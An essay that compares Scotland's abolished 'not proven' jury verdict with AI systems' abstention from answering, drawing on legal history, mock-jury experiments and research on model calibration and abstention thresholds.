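# What Scotland's "not proven" verdict shows about letting AI systems abstain

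## The third verdict and the AI answer it resembles

"Not proven" was a third verdict in Scottish criminal trials, where most courts in the English-speaking world have only guilty and not guilty. It was an acquittal, so the accused went free, just as after a verdict of not guilty. Scotland ended the verdict in all new trials from 1 January 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*.

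AI systems that answer questions can have a third option too. A chatbot asked whether a claim is true may say yes or no, or it may say that it does not know or that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Researchers call this third kind of reply an abstention. They want more abstentions because the language model behind a chatbot can produce a fluent falsehood when it has no good answer. But abstaining may have side effects, such as replacing answers that would have been right or misleading readers. Scots had similar worries about the not proven verdict, and *Beyond Doubt* (Chalmers, Leverick and Munro, 2022) traces the dispute back to at least 1846.

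### How a Scottish jury reached its verdict

Before 2026 a Scottish criminal jury had 15 members, could convict on eight votes and chose between three verdicts. Duff (1999) remarked in *The Scottish Criminal Jury* that even many Scots regarded the choice of three verdicts as illogical and unprincipled. Juries elsewhere in the common-law world usually have 12 members and two verdicts, and they must agree unanimously or nearly so. If they cannot, the jury "hangs" and the trial ends without a verdict.

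The Scottish Government's 2019 study *Scottish jury research* explains why a Scottish jury could not hang. Unless at least eight of the 15 jurors favoured guilty, the accused went free, since both of the other verdicts were acquittals. If seven jurors voted guilty, four not guilty and four not proven, the accused was acquitted because eight jurors wanted an acquittal. Whichever acquittal verdict had more votes was returned, and under *Kerr v HM Advocate* (1992) a tie counted as not proven. A jury could therefore return "not proven" when only four of its 15 members had chosen it.

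A conviction still took eight votes if jurors fell ill and dropped out. The Law Society of Scotland's *Jury still out on verdicts* notes that a juror could also decline to vote, under the 1984 decision *Allison v HM Advocate*, though judges did not tell juries this. A juror who declined to vote therefore helped the accused as much as one who voted to acquit.

Judges told juries only a sentence or two about the third verdict. In the standard wording, which the Scottish Government study used for its volunteer jurors, not guilty and not proven "have the same effect, acquittal", and the accused cannot be tried again for the same offence. (Since 2011 prosecutors have been able to ask for a second trial in a few situations, such as a later confession, but the rule is the same after either acquittal.) Chalmers and colleagues report that, in a line of decisions from 1989 to 2002, the appeal court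 discouraged judges from trying to explain how the two acquittals differed. The standard textbook on Scottish criminal procedure advised telling juries nothing about what not proven meant.

The University of Aberdeen School of Law's *The Scottish Jury System in 2020* disputes that this left the verdict undefined. It argues that the case law, and the manual from which judges take their directions, gave the verdict more meaning than the 2019 study recognised. That may be so, but that meaning was for lawyers, and the appeal court did not want judges to tell jurors about it.

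By Duff's figures, juries tried fewer than one in a hundred people prosecuted in 1994–95. Judges sitting alone and lay justices could also return not proven, but did so less often. According to Chalmers and colleagues, the verdict made up 30.5 per cent of acquittals by juries between 2015 and 2020, and 14.7 per cent of acquittals in lower-level trials without a jury.

### Where the verdict came from

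In Scotland, not guilty is an older verdict than not proven, despite a common claim that not proven was the original acquittal. Chalmers and Leverick explain this in *No, 'not proven' did not come first*, relying on Ian Willock's 1966 history of the Scottish jury. Early juries pronounced on guilt or innocence without fixed forms of words. By the 17th century the standard expression for a conviction was "fylet, culpable and convict", and for an acquittal "clene, innocent and acquit". Versions of "guilty" and "not guilty", including "nocht giltie", go back to the 16th century.

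Verdicts began to use the language of proof after a change in how prosecutors drafted charges. During the 17th century, prosecutors began writing long indictments as syllogisms. The major premise stated that a certain kind of conduct deserved punishment, the minor premise listed what the accused had allegedly done, and the conclusion was that the accused should be punished. Around the Restoration of the monarchy in 1660, juries stopped ruling on the conclusion. They instead returned "special verdicts" that found each alleged fact proven or not proven, and the judge inferred guilt or innocence from those findings.

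The 1728 trial of James Carnegie of Finhaven showed how much power juries had given up. After a funeral and heavy drinking, another guest pushed Carnegie into a ditch. Carnegie climbed out, drew his sword and lunged at the guest, but killed the Earl of Strathmore, who had stepped between them. Nobody could dispute the killing, so a "proven" verdict would in effect have obliged the judge to convict Carnegie of murder, a hanging offence. Carnegie's counsel told the jurors that they had the right to judge the whole case, not just the facts, and they found him not guilty.

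Juries kept saying "not proven" after they regained their old right. The phrase had meant that the prosecution had failed to establish a particular fact. By the 19th century lawyers regarded special verdicts as irrelevant, and juries were using the phrase about the charge as a whole, so it became a second way of saying that the prosecution had failed to establish guilt. Willock called the verdict's appearance "a pure historical accident", and Chalmers and Leverick call "not proven" the "interloper" among Scottish verdicts. Juries nevertheless used it in as many as three-quarters of acquittals in the late 19th century. Chalmers and colleagues put the share at around 30 per cent for recent years.

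### Three reasons for not answering

The AI counterpart is harder to define, because a reply such as "I can't answer that" can have quite different causes. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test built from more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, defines abstention broadly as any response that refrains from directly answering, including a partial answer or one hedged with caveats. A narrower definition, in which the system explicitly chooses not to answer a question, is more useful for a comparison with verdicts.

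*Know Your Limits*, a research survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), groups the causes of abstention under the question itself, the model's knowledge, and human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, by Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), illustrates each cause with a pair of requests that differ by only a few words. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" has no single answer because more than one film has that title, but adding "2006" before "film" gives it one. "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" asks about a book that does not exist, so training could not have supplied the author, whereas the same question about *Pride and Prejudice* is easy. The last pair contrasts a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock with a request for one on drafting a weekly meal plan.

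When a model doesn't know an answer, the answer usually exists somewhere. For example, if a model doesn't know the opening hours of a village library, the honest reply is "I don't know", and a better-informed model or a telephone call would provide the answer.

A better model does not help when the available evidence cannot settle the question. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give. The accurate reply is "undetermined", because the dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned. Adding the weight would make this question answerable, but other questions would stay open however much the user added, because they have no documented and commonly agreed answer. The test puts those questions in a separate category labelled "answer unknown".

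A model may also refuse on policy grounds. It may know how to pick a lock but decline to explain because its developers judged that the instructions might cause harm. Such a refusal doesn't show how strong the evidence is or how much the model knows. Kirichenko and colleagues exclude refusals over policy, safety or copyright for that reason, and they also fall outside the comparison with not proven, which concerns ignorance and missing evidence.

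The causes of abstention are harder to keep apart in a working system than in theory. Wen and colleagues write the decision to abstain as a function *r* of three scores, each between 0 and 1: *a* for how answerable the question is, *c* for the model's confidence in its draft answer, and *h* for how well the question and the draft accord with human values. The system abstains (*r* = 1) if any score is 0 and answers (*r* = 0) if all three are 1. For scores in between, the designer chooses a rule to combine them. A user who gets a refusal with no explanation doesn't see any of the scores. The causes also overlap somewhat inside the model. When Itai and colleagues altered a small model's internal activity along the direction associated with one cause of abstention, the model's rate of abstaining for the other causes changed too.

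### Calibration, threshold and coverage

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives each answer a probability of being right. The probability is 90 per cent for 40 of the answers, 70 per cent for another 40, and 30 per cent for the remaining 20.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. This model is well calibrated if about 36 of the 40 answers at 90 per cent are correct, along with 28 of those at 70 per cent and 6 of those at 30 per cent. If only 20 of the 40 answers at 90 per cent were correct, the model would be badly overconfident.

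A threshold is the probability of being right that a decision-maker must exceed before committing to an answer. Wen and colleagues describe the typical way to make a model abstain as estimating its confidence in a response and withholding the response if that confidence is below the threshold. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the model above would answer 80 questions and abstain on 20.

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, so it is 80 per cent at that threshold. Raising the threshold to 80 per cent lowers coverage to 40 per cent.

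| Threshold | Coverage | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 50% | 80% | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| 80% | 40% | 36 | 4 | 90% |

The strictest setting removes 26 of the 30 errors, but it also withholds 34 answers that would have been right. Whether it is worth using depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The figures hold only for a calibrated model. If the model's stated probabilities are wrong, a threshold of 80 per cent does not ensure that each answer it gives has at least an 80 per cent chance of being right.

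Criminal trials also have a threshold. Jurors may convict only if the evidence proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a high standard with no official number. In Scotland, this standard separated guilty from both acquittal verdicts, not guilty and not proven. There was no second threshold between the two acquittals, so jurors who wanted to treat them differently had to draw the line themselves.

### How far the comparison goes

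A "not proven" verdict and an AI's abstention are most alike at the moment of choice. The juror or model faces a question with two plain answers, lacks firm grounds for choosing either, and can give a third response that seems to avoid both. The two cases are less alike in what happens to the question afterwards.

"Not proven" closed the case in the accused's favour. In AI testing terms, a Scottish jury had a coverage of 100 per cent, because it always disposed of the charge. It could do so because a criminal trial has a default: if the prosecution fails to prove its case, the accused goes free. The dog owner has no such default. If the AI abstains, she still needs a dose, but she can weigh the dog and ask again, or ring the vet. *Abstain-R1* (2026) builds on this by presenting a model that is rewarded in training for declining an unanswerable question and then stating what is missing. The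 model pointed out missing details where other models filled them in and chose a diagnosis.

In that respect an abstention is more like a hung jury, the one outcome the Scottish rules made impossible. The University of Aberdeen School of Law's *Hung jury* describes the hung jury as "a de facto third verdict". Unlike a not proven verdict, a hung jury leaves the charge undecided, and another trial is often possible.

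The system around the model can reintroduce a default, though. If a bank's software blocks only payments that a model labels fraudulent, an answer of "undetermined" lets the payment through and so works as an acquittal. If the software blocks every payment that the model has not cleared, the same answer works as a conviction. How closely an abstention resembles not proven therefore depends partly on whoever decides how the system responds to it.

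The 17th-century use of "not proven" is in one way closer to the AI answer than the modern use is. A jury that returned special verdicts reported on single facts and left the consequences to a judge. A model is in roughly the same position when it assesses a factual claim for a person who must then act on it.

Jurors also get much less feedback than language models do. Fifteen people sit through one trial and reach a verdict, and usually nobody can tell them afterwards whether they were right. A language model is trained on many thousands of examples before it reaches users. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the usual stages: the model first learns to imitate good responses, then developers adjust it towards responses that people prefer, and more recently they have added rewards for answers that a program can check. Each score makes the model slightly more likely to repeat what was rewarded.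 An experiment with jurors therefore measures how people react to an option they may be using for the first time, while a model's use of abstention depends heavily on how training rewarded abstaining.

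## How a third verdict changed mock jurors' votes

Researchers have tested the effect of a third verdict on mock jurors, volunteers who judge a staged or written trial, by giving some of them two verdicts to choose from and others three. Jurors with three were less likely to vote guilty, even though the two Scottish acquittals, "not guilty" and "not proven", had the same legal effect.

### What a fixed threshold predicts

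A juror might believe that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If she puts the probability of guilt at *p*, the expected harm is 10 × (1 − *p*) if she convicts and *p* if she acquits. Convicting does less harm only if *p* is above 10/11, so her threshold for convicting is about 91 per cent.

A juror who convicts only when the probability of guilt is above 91 per cent should do so whether there are one or two acquittal verdicts. Suppose 40 out of 100 such jurors put the probability above that threshold. Those 40 convict under either system. The other 60 all vote not guilty under a two-verdict system, and divide between not guilty and not proven under a three-verdict system. Jackson, Curley and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions*, expect this of a rational juror and treat any change in convictions as a sign of cognitive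 bias.

That may be a little harsh, because the prediction assumes that jurors believe the judge's instruction that both acquittals have the same effect. A juror who thinks that not proven leaves a guilty man under suspicion may regard it as a smaller mistake than clearing him outright. If she thinks it half as bad, her threshold for convicting rises to 10/10.5, about 95 per cent (ignoring what the label might do to an innocent man). She will then convict less often without having misjudged the evidence.

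### Small experiments with mixed results

The first experiments seemed to support the prediction. Smithson, Deady and Gracik (2007) had 104 volunteers read about a murder trial and a civil case against a city council over a death. Half chose from two verdicts and half from three, then everyone voted again with the other set. Jackson and colleagues later counted only the first votes. In the murder case, 9 of 52 people voted guilty with two verdicts and 5 of 52 with three. In the civil case the difference went the other way, with 26 of 52 for two verdicts and 33 of 52 for three. In a second experiment, which used a recording of a murder trial, 6 of 24 votes were guilty with two verdicts and 2 of 24 with three.

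Smithson's team concluded that not proven drew people away from "full acquittals" more than from convictions. The researchers who ran the Scottish Government's 2019 study pointed out that both Scottish acquittal verdicts, not guilty and not proven, are full acquittals. A juror who moves from not guilty to not proven is therefore still voting to acquit, while one who moves from guilty to not proven is no longer voting to convict. The fixed-threshold prediction allows any number of jurors to move from not guilty to not proven but none to move there from guilty. An experiment with a few dozen people per group could easily miss moves from guilty.

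Hope and colleagues (2008) ran two studies. In the first, 104 people read a summary of a sexual assault trial and voted alone. Of those with two verdicts to choose from, 61 per cent convicted, compared with 52 per cent of those with three, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second, 28 juries of four to eight people read about a non-sexual assault, in versions with weak, moderate or strong prosecution evidence. Across the three versions, 35 per cent of jurors favoured conviction with two verdicts and 22 per cent with three, but the number of verdicts mattered only when the evidence was moderate. We would expect this if a third verdict mainly affects jurors who are close to their threshold for convicting, since few people convict on weak evidence or hesitate over strong evidence under either system.

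Curley and colleagues (2019) played two recordings of about six minutes each to 128 people, mostly students, who could choose from two verdicts in one case and three in the other. Counting only the first case each person heard, the researchers found no significant difference in convictions. *Verdictspotting* then reported that when the same people's votes in both cases were counted, guilty and not guilty verdicts were both more common under the two-verdict system. There were 42 guilty votes with two verdicts and 26 with three.

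None of these experiments was much like a trial. The mock jurors read a summary or listened to a short recording, and they didn't discuss the case with anyone else except in Hope's second study.

### Sixty-four juries and two films

The 2019 study was larger and much more realistic. According to the Scottish Government report, recruiters in Edinburgh and Glasgow signed up members of the public eligible for jury service and gave them £50 each. The volunteers watched one of two films, each about an hour long, which a professional company had shot at the High Court in Edinburgh with actors and a retired judge. In one film a man accused of rape claimed that the woman had consented, and in the other a man accused of assault claimed self-defence. The researchers made both scripts ambiguous so that jurors would argue about guilt and think about the difference between the two acquittal verdicts.

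Half of the 64 juries could choose between two verdicts, and half could choose among three. The researchers also varied the size of the jury (12 or 15 people) and the majority it needed (a simple majority, or unanimity relaxed after 70 minutes to allow two dissenters). Each jury watched one of two filmed trials, which made 16 combinations with four juries in each. The film of each trial was the same for every jury until the judge's closing words about the verdicts and the majority. The 863 jurors each recorded a preferred verdict in private, deliberated for up to 90 minutes, and then recorded a preference again.

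| Jurors' own preference | Guilty | Not guilty | Not proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deliberating, two verdicts | 38% | 62% | – |
| Before deliberating, three verdicts | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| After deliberating, two verdicts | 31% | 69% | – |
| After deliberating, three verdicts | 22% | 14% | 65% |

Most of the movement fits the fixed-threshold prediction. Before the jurors discussed the case, the share favouring not guilty was 39 points lower in the three-verdict group. But the share favouring guilty was also 10 points lower, and under the prediction it should not have changed. Roughly one in five of the jurors who chose not proven would apparently have convicted if they had been offered only two verdicts. Group discussion cannot have caused this 10-point gap, because it had not yet begun. The gap also remained in a statistical model that allowed for the trial, the jury's size and majority,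 and the jurors' gender, age and education, according to a note in the Scottish Government report.

When the researchers looked at each trial separately, the gap was significant only in the assault trial. After deliberation, 25 per cent of jurors in that trial favoured guilty when they had two verdicts to choose from, and 13 per cent did when they had three. In the rape trial, the figures were 37 and 30 per cent. Each trial had only about 430 jurors, so a real difference of seven points could easily fail to reach significance. The rape result therefore doesn't show whether the third verdict had a smaller effect there or none.

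Whole juries did not convict less often when they had the third verdict. According to Scottish Government figures, four of the 32 juries with three verdicts convicted, compared with three of the 32 with two. The third verdict changed how juries acquitted. Of the 26 acquittals by three-verdict juries, 24 were not proven, including all 12 in the rape trial. The other seven juries, five with two verdicts and two with three, had to reach a unanimous or near-unanimous verdict and could not do so in time.

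With so few juries, only a very large difference in verdicts would have shown up, so we can't conclude that the effect on jurors disappears in the jury room. How much a shift among jurors changes the verdict also depends on how likely they were to vote guilty in the first place. In a simple model, 15 jurors vote independently and never change their minds, and eight votes are needed to convict. If each juror has a 60 per cent chance of voting guilty, the jury convicts 79 per cent of the time. If a third verdict lowers that chance to 50 per cent, the jury convicts half the time. A drop from 20 to 10 per cent would make almost no difference, because even at 20 per cent the jury convicts less than once in 200 trials.

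Real jurors influence each other, but 30 of the 32 simple-majority juries in the study returned the verdict that most of their members had favoured at the start. 51 of the 64 juries started with a majority for acquittal, so most of them could lose a guilty vote or two without changing the result. The researchers concluded that removing not proven might lead to more convictions over many trials, but they declined to estimate how many.

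The majority a jury needed had a stronger influence on deliberation. Afterwards, 32 per cent of jurors in simple-majority juries favoured guilty, compared with 20 per cent of those who had to seek unanimity. Under the combination that Scottish courts then used (15 jurors, a simple majority and three verdicts), the figure was 30 per cent. Removing only the not proven verdict raised it to 37 per cent, the highest of the eight combinations. The lowest was 3 per cent, in 12-person juries with three verdicts and a unanimity rule.

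### Ten mock trials together

Jackson and colleagues combined these results with those of a newer experiment in a meta-analysis to get a better estimate of the effect. They searched 11 databases and kept only studies that randomly assigned people to choose from two or three verdicts in the same trial and reported exact numbers of convictions and acquittals. Ten mock trials from five reports qualified. In the newest, *Proven and not proven* (2022), Curley, Munro and colleagues showed volunteers a 53-minute film of a murder trial staged with legal professionals and a judge. For the 2019 study, Jackson and colleagues used only the votes that jurors cast before deliberating.

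| Mock trial | Guilty votes, two verdicts | Guilty votes, three verdicts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smithson 2007, murder (text) | 9 of 52 | 5 of 52 | 0.51 |
| Smithson 2007, civil case (text) | 26 of 52 | 33 of 52 | 1.74 |
| Smithson 2007, murder (audio) | 6 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 0.27 |
| Hope 2008, sexual assault (text) | 27 of 44 | 31 of 60 | 0.67 |
| Hope 2008, assault (text) | 24 of 69 | 16 of 73 | 0.53 |
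| Scottish Government 2019, rape (film) | 95 of 214 | 75 of 215 | 0.67 |
| Scottish Government 2019, assault (film) | 69 of 216 | 43 of 218 | 0.52 |
| Curley 2019, first homicide (audio) | 27 of 64 | 14 of 64 | 0.38 |
| Curley 2019, second homicide (audio) | 15 of 64 | 12 of 64 | 0.75 |
| Curley and colleagues 2022, murder (film) | 46 of 78 | 28 of 79 | 0.38 |
| All ten | 344 of 877 | 259 of 901 | 0.63 |

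The odds of a conviction are the number of people who convicted divided by the number who acquitted. With two verdicts, 344 convicted and 533 acquitted, so the odds were 0.645. With three verdicts, 259 convicted and 642 acquitted, so the odds were 0.403. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of about 0.63. A ratio of 1 would mean the third verdict made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means it made conviction less likely.

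Simple pooling treats the ten trials as one, although some involved much stronger evidence than others. Jackson and colleagues therefore also fitted a model that compares the two groups within each trial and averages the comparisons, allowing the effect to vary from trial to trial. This gave an odds ratio of 0.59 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.76).

An odds ratio of 0.59 means that the odds of conviction were about 41 per cent lower, which is easy to misread as 41 per cent fewer convictions. The conviction rate is more useful for a courtroom. It fell from 39.2 to 28.7 per cent, a drop of 10.5 percentage points, or about 27 per cent fewer convictions.

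A separate calculation comparing not guilty with every other verdict gave an odds ratio of 0.12, so not guilty lost far more support than guilty did. In the 2022 murder trial, for instance, 32 of 78 people voted not guilty when they had two verdicts, but only 4 of 79 did when they had three. Jurors seem to have used not proven mainly in place of not guilty, as predicted, but it also replaced some guilty votes.

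The trials' consistency is more persuasive than any single result. Only three of the ten show a significant effect on their own, but nine have a ratio below 1. If the third verdict made no difference, at least nine of ten trials would have a ratio below 1 only about 1% of the time. The exception is the civil case, where the defendant was a council and nobody faced a criminal conviction. Excluding it changes the overall ratio only from 0.59 to 0.55.

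The 1,778 "jurors" are actually votes from 1,546 people, 232 of whom judged two trials. Nearly half of the votes come from the 2019 study, so the meta-analysis as a whole does not independently confirm that study. The other eight trials, pooled on their own, do provide independent confirmation, with convictions falling from 40 to 30 per cent, almost the same drop.

Rape trials are the main uncertainty. Curley, Lages and colleagues (2024), in *Rape Myths and Verdict Systems*, showed an edited version of the 2019 rape film to 180 people recruited online. When jurors had two verdicts to choose from, 28 of 60 convicted, compared with 23 of 55 when they had three. The difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that false beliefs about rape may keep convictions so low that a third verdict has little room to lower them further (a floor effect). That doesn't fit the numbers very well,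 because almost half of the jurors with two verdicts convicted, and in the 2019 study guilty votes were more common in the rape trial than in the assault trial, where the effect was clearer.

Mock jurors convicted less often with three verdicts than with two in Hope's sexual assault case, the 2019 rape film and the 2024 experiment, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Adding up the votes from all three gives conviction rates of 47 per cent with two verdicts and 39 per cent with three. This method is crude, but the result looks more like a somewhat smaller effect than no effect.

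### Why fewer jurors convicted

One explanation is that jurors compromise. People often avoid extremes, and not proven sounds like a midpoint between guilty and not guilty, so an undecided juror can choose it. Without that option she has to pick a side, and some jurors in her position will pick guilty. Jackson and colleagues add that jurors tend to form a leaning early in a trial and then interpret later evidence to suit it. A juror who leans early towards not proven may never come to see the evidence as the prosecution does.

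Another explanation is the wording. "Guilty" and "not guilty" can sound like statements about what the accused did, while "not proven" is plainly about the evidence. A juror who thinks "he probably did it" may find it easier to say "not proven" than "not guilty". The phrase may also draw attention to gaps in the prosecution's case.

Jackson and colleagues also consider the decoy effect from consumer research, which seems a weak explanation for the verdicts. A shop that sells a small cheap jug and a large expensive one can steer customers towards the large one by adding a third that costs as much as the large one but holds less. Hardly anyone buys the third jug, but it makes the large one look like good value. If not proven worked as a decoy for not guilty, few jurors would choose it and not guilty would gain votes. But not proven was the most popular verdict in both of the 2019 trials, and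 support for not guilty fell sharply. Jackson and colleagues suggest that not proven may instead remind jurors to acquit when the evidence does not establish guilt, but this explanation is hard to distinguish from the one about wording.

The 2022 murder experiment tested the number of verdicts separately from their wording. Curley and colleagues gave a third group of volunteers only two verdicts, "proven" and "not proven". If convictions fall because jurors want a middle option, this group should have convicted about as often as the group choosing between "guilty" and "not guilty", since neither group had a middle option.

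| Verdicts available | Convicted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty, not guilty | 46 of 78 | 59% |
| Guilty, not guilty, not proven | 28 of 79 | 35% |
| Proven, not proven | 20 of 70 | 29% |

The proven/not proven group convicted about as rarely as the three-verdict group, and both convicted significantly less often than the guilty/not guilty group. The researchers had expected the proven/not proven group to convict more often than the three-verdict group. The result is evidence that the wording of the verdicts matters and that compromise is not the whole explanation. Compromise may still have played a part, because the three-verdict group may have convicted less often for a different reason than the proven/not proven group.

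When asked how certain they would need to be on a scale from 0 to 100, the volunteers gave a median of 99 for a guilty verdict and 95 for a proven one. A lower threshold should produce more convictions, yet the people who could vote "proven" convicted least. Perhaps the wording changed how strong the evidence seemed rather than how much they required. Or perhaps people are poor judges of their own thresholds, since a typical requirement of 99 per cent certainty is hard to reconcile with 59 per cent of a group convicting after a 53-minute film. The volunteers also watched only one trial, alone and online, and did not discuss it, so the effect of wording needs to be tested again with other crimes and real deliberation.

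An AI system that checks factual claims would need a different starting prediction, because "undetermined" does not mean the same as "false". A sensible model given this option should use it to replace the "true" and "false" answers it was least sure of. A fall in "true" answers would therefore not be a bias in itself, as a fall in convictions by jurors arguably is. A tester can still use the mock-jury method by putting the same questions to a model with and without the third option, varying the option's wording, and counting which answers disappear.

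The tester can also check whether the answers that disappeared when the system could abstain were right. Jury researchers cannot do this, because a scripted trial has no true verdict to compare with. Their experiments show that the third verdict lowered convictions, but not whether the convictions it prevented were justified by the evidence.

### Whether mock juries mislead

Critics of the 2019 study mostly accept its results but question what they mean for real courts. In its *Response to the Scottish Jury Research Findings* (2020), JUSTICE Scotland, a law reform and human rights organisation, compared the verdicts of the three-verdict mock juries with court statistics for 2018–19. It argued that the two differed too much to justify reform.

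| | Mock juries | Scottish courts |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction rate, rape | 19% | 47% |
| Conviction rate, assault | 6% | 66% |
| Not proven as a share of acquittals, rape | 100% | 40% |
| Not proven as a share of acquittals, assault | 86% | 23% |

The court figures for assault cover attempted murder and serious assault, and the mock figures come from only 16 juries for each trial. The gap is still wide, but the researchers had expected something like it, since they wrote ambiguous scripts and many real cases are less evenly matched. A low conviction rate does not invalidate the comparison between two and three verdicts, because both groups watched the same film. However, the ten-point drop is likely to be larger than the average drop across all trials, because a third verdict would probably change very few votes when the evidence is overwhelming.

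Lorimer argues in *Mock jury research should not be the basis for reform* that "finely balanced" evidence in the scripts suggests a case that could go either way, which is closer to the standard for a civil claim. A better test would place the evidence right at the line of reasonable doubt. The criticism is fair, although he admits that such a script would be difficult to write. Lorimer also noticed that three of the 16 rape juries that could choose from three verdicts convicted, compared with one of the 16 that could choose from two. He wondered whether the third verdict filters out uncertain jurors and leaves more certain ones voting guilty, but a difference of two juries is too small to support that.

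Cheryl Thomas, who directs the Jury Project at University College London, objects to using volunteers as mock jurors. Scottish Legal News' *New research finds jurors do not subscribe to rape myths* reports her survey of 1,175 people who had served on juries, 87 per cent of whom would have opted out if they could. She argues that volunteers are by definition unlike these people, however well their ages and occupations match the population. Her main evidence that this difference matters is a study of 771 real jurors in England and Wales, hardly any of whom believed the common rape myths that researchers had heard from mock jurors.

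One of the 2019 researchers replied in a letter published by Scottish Legal News, *Myth of 'no myths' is a myth*, that all their mock jurors were eligible for compulsory jury service. That does not really meet the objection, since eligible people can still be willing to serve. Chalmers, Leverick and Munro (2021) give a better answer in *Why the Jury Is, and Should Still be, Out on Rape Deliberation*. Thomas's study differed from earlier ones in several ways besides its participants, so nobody can tell whether real jurors hold different views or whether her questions produced different replies. In *Myths about myths?*, Daly, Smith and colleagues (2023), who include three of the 2019 researchers, also reject as false the division between "real" jurors and other research participants.

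That argument is about attitudes to rape and bears only indirectly on the third verdict. Volunteers may well convict more or less often than conscripts, but the experiments assigned volunteers to both groups, so any such difference would largely cancel out. Self-selection would make the results misleading only if volunteers reacted differently to the words "not proven" than conscripts do. This is possible, perhaps because people who volunteer for jury studies enjoy fine distinctions, but neither side has offered evidence about it.

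The two sides had argued about methods before the 2019 study began, when each held almost the opposite of its later position. Chalmers and Leverick (2016), in *Jury Research in Scotland*, warned that no simulation could reproduce the length and solemnity of a real trial, and that volunteers might compromise sooner because they wanted to go home. They preferred to ask real jurors why they chose one acquittal over the other, though this would have required changing the law that protects the secrecy of jury deliberations. Thomas favoured simulations, but with people who had just finished jury service at court. Chalmers and Leverick doubted that this was better, since such jurors would arrive with another judge's directions fresh in their minds.

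They did agree that only a simulation could show how juries of different sizes, with different verdicts available, would decide the same facts. Real Scottish juries could not supply this comparison because they all had three verdicts to choose from. English juries had two, but they also differed from Scottish juries in size and required majority, and heard cases that Scotland's requirement for corroborating evidence might have kept out of court.

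## Whether juries used the verdict to avoid hard decisions

Critics of the not proven verdict complained for generations that it let jurors avoid making a decision. The Scottish Government's 2021 consultation paper, *The not proven verdict and related reforms*, lists this among the traditional arguments for abolition. A rape complainer known as Miss M, whose case ended in a not proven verdict in 2015, made a similar complaint when Parliament voted to abolish the verdict in 2025. The Law Society of Scotland's *From three verdicts to two* reports that she would have preferred not guilty, because then at least "the jury make a decision".

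In law, not proven was as much a decision as not guilty, so if jurors were avoiding anything, it was the work or discomfort of judging. Nobody can observe that directly, but it should have visible effects. Jurors who had the third verdict available might put in less effort than jurors who had only two. Those who chose it might give thinner reasons than those who chose not guilty. Juries might also choose it by default, even when the evidence clearly pointed one way. Frequent use alone is weak evidence of avoidance, because juries may hear many cases in which the evidence falls short.

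### Effort in the jury room

The best evidence on how much effort juries made comes from the 2019 Scottish Government study of mock juries. The researchers recorded the deliberations and noted which points of evidence each jury raised. Juries that reached a verdict took 45 minutes on average (54 for the rape trial and 37 for the assault trial). Having a third verdict made no significant difference to the time taken, the number of points of evidence raised or how fully jurors took part.

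With only 32 juries on each side, the study could have missed a real difference. It did find that juries seeking unanimity deliberated for 54 minutes on average, compared with 37 for those needing a simple majority. If the third verdict had shortened deliberation by 15 minutes, the study would probably have detected that too, but it might have missed a cut of five minutes. Deliberation time is also a rough guide to effort. The juries seeking unanimity talked for longer without covering more of the evidence, and some of the longest discussions were disorganised or deadlocked.

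The researchers found one difference in what juries discussed. Those with two verdicts were more likely to talk about what "reasonable doubt" means, and the researchers could not say why. One possible reason, which would support the critics, is that a juror who thinks the accused probably did it, and who can only choose guilty or not guilty, has to decide whether "probably" is enough. With a third verdict, she can vote not proven without deciding that.

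The extra discussion did not bring jurors closer to the legal standard, though. The judge had told them that proof beyond reasonable doubt is less than certainty, and that a reasonable doubt is one that would make them hesitate over an important decision in their own lives. Jurors who discussed the standard often demanded more proof than this. One thought that even someone who was "99 and three-quarters sure" had to go with the remaining quarter percent of doubt.

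Juries spent little time discussing the not proven verdict itself. Of the 32 that could use it, 11 discussed its meaning or consequences in some detail and five did not discuss them at all. Four of those five still returned it. The judge had said only that both acquittals had the same effect, which left little to discuss, so their silence was not necessarily careless. A jury could argue hard about whether the prosecution had proved its case and then quickly choose between the two acquittals.

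These measures don't cover what jurors did before they started talking. Half of the jurors who had three verdicts to choose from already favoured not proven when the film ended. Some of them may have stopped weighing the evidence halfway through because a comfortable answer was available, and a discussion of normal length afterwards would not reveal this.

### The reasons jurors gave

Jurors' explanations seem at first to support the claim that they used not proven to avoid hard decisions. In the rape trial, 42 per cent of those who favoured not proven cited specific evidence, compared with 65 per cent of those who favoured not guilty. According to the Scottish Government report, the not proven group tended to give general reasons, such as that there was not enough evidence to convict. The report describes this gap only for the rape trial.

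But the two groups were explaining different beliefs. Jurors who chose not guilty tended to think that the accused was innocent or that a prosecution witness was lying, and a juror can point to the statement she thinks is a lie. Jurors who chose not proven tended to think that proof was missing, which is harder to be specific about. In the rape trial, 34 per cent of the not proven group said that the case had not been proved beyond reasonable doubt, against 19 per cent of the not guilty group. In the assault trial, 60 per cent of the not proven group cited insufficient evidence, against 41 per cent of the not guilty group. These reasons may be general, but they are the legal grounds for acquittal, which does not require a juror to believe that the accused is innocent.

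Avoidance is more plausible among jurors who said they could not choose between the two sides' accounts. In the rape trial, 28 per cent of those favouring not proven gave this reason, compared with 12 per cent of those favouring not guilty. In the assault trial, the figures were 17 and 6 per cent. One juror compared the assault to a quarrel between two children and said, "I wasn't really there so I can't decide which of you". Jurors do not witness the events they judge, so this reasoning would excuse them from deciding any case. The juror's vote may still have been correct, because the prosecution has not proved its case if a juror has honestly tried and cannot tell which account is true.

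Other jurors chose not proven after making a hard decision. One believed the complainer in the rape trial but thought her evidence lacked the corroboration that Scots law requires. Another believed that the accused was guilty and chose not proven "really reluctantly". Both set aside their own belief about what had happened because the evidence did not meet the legal test.

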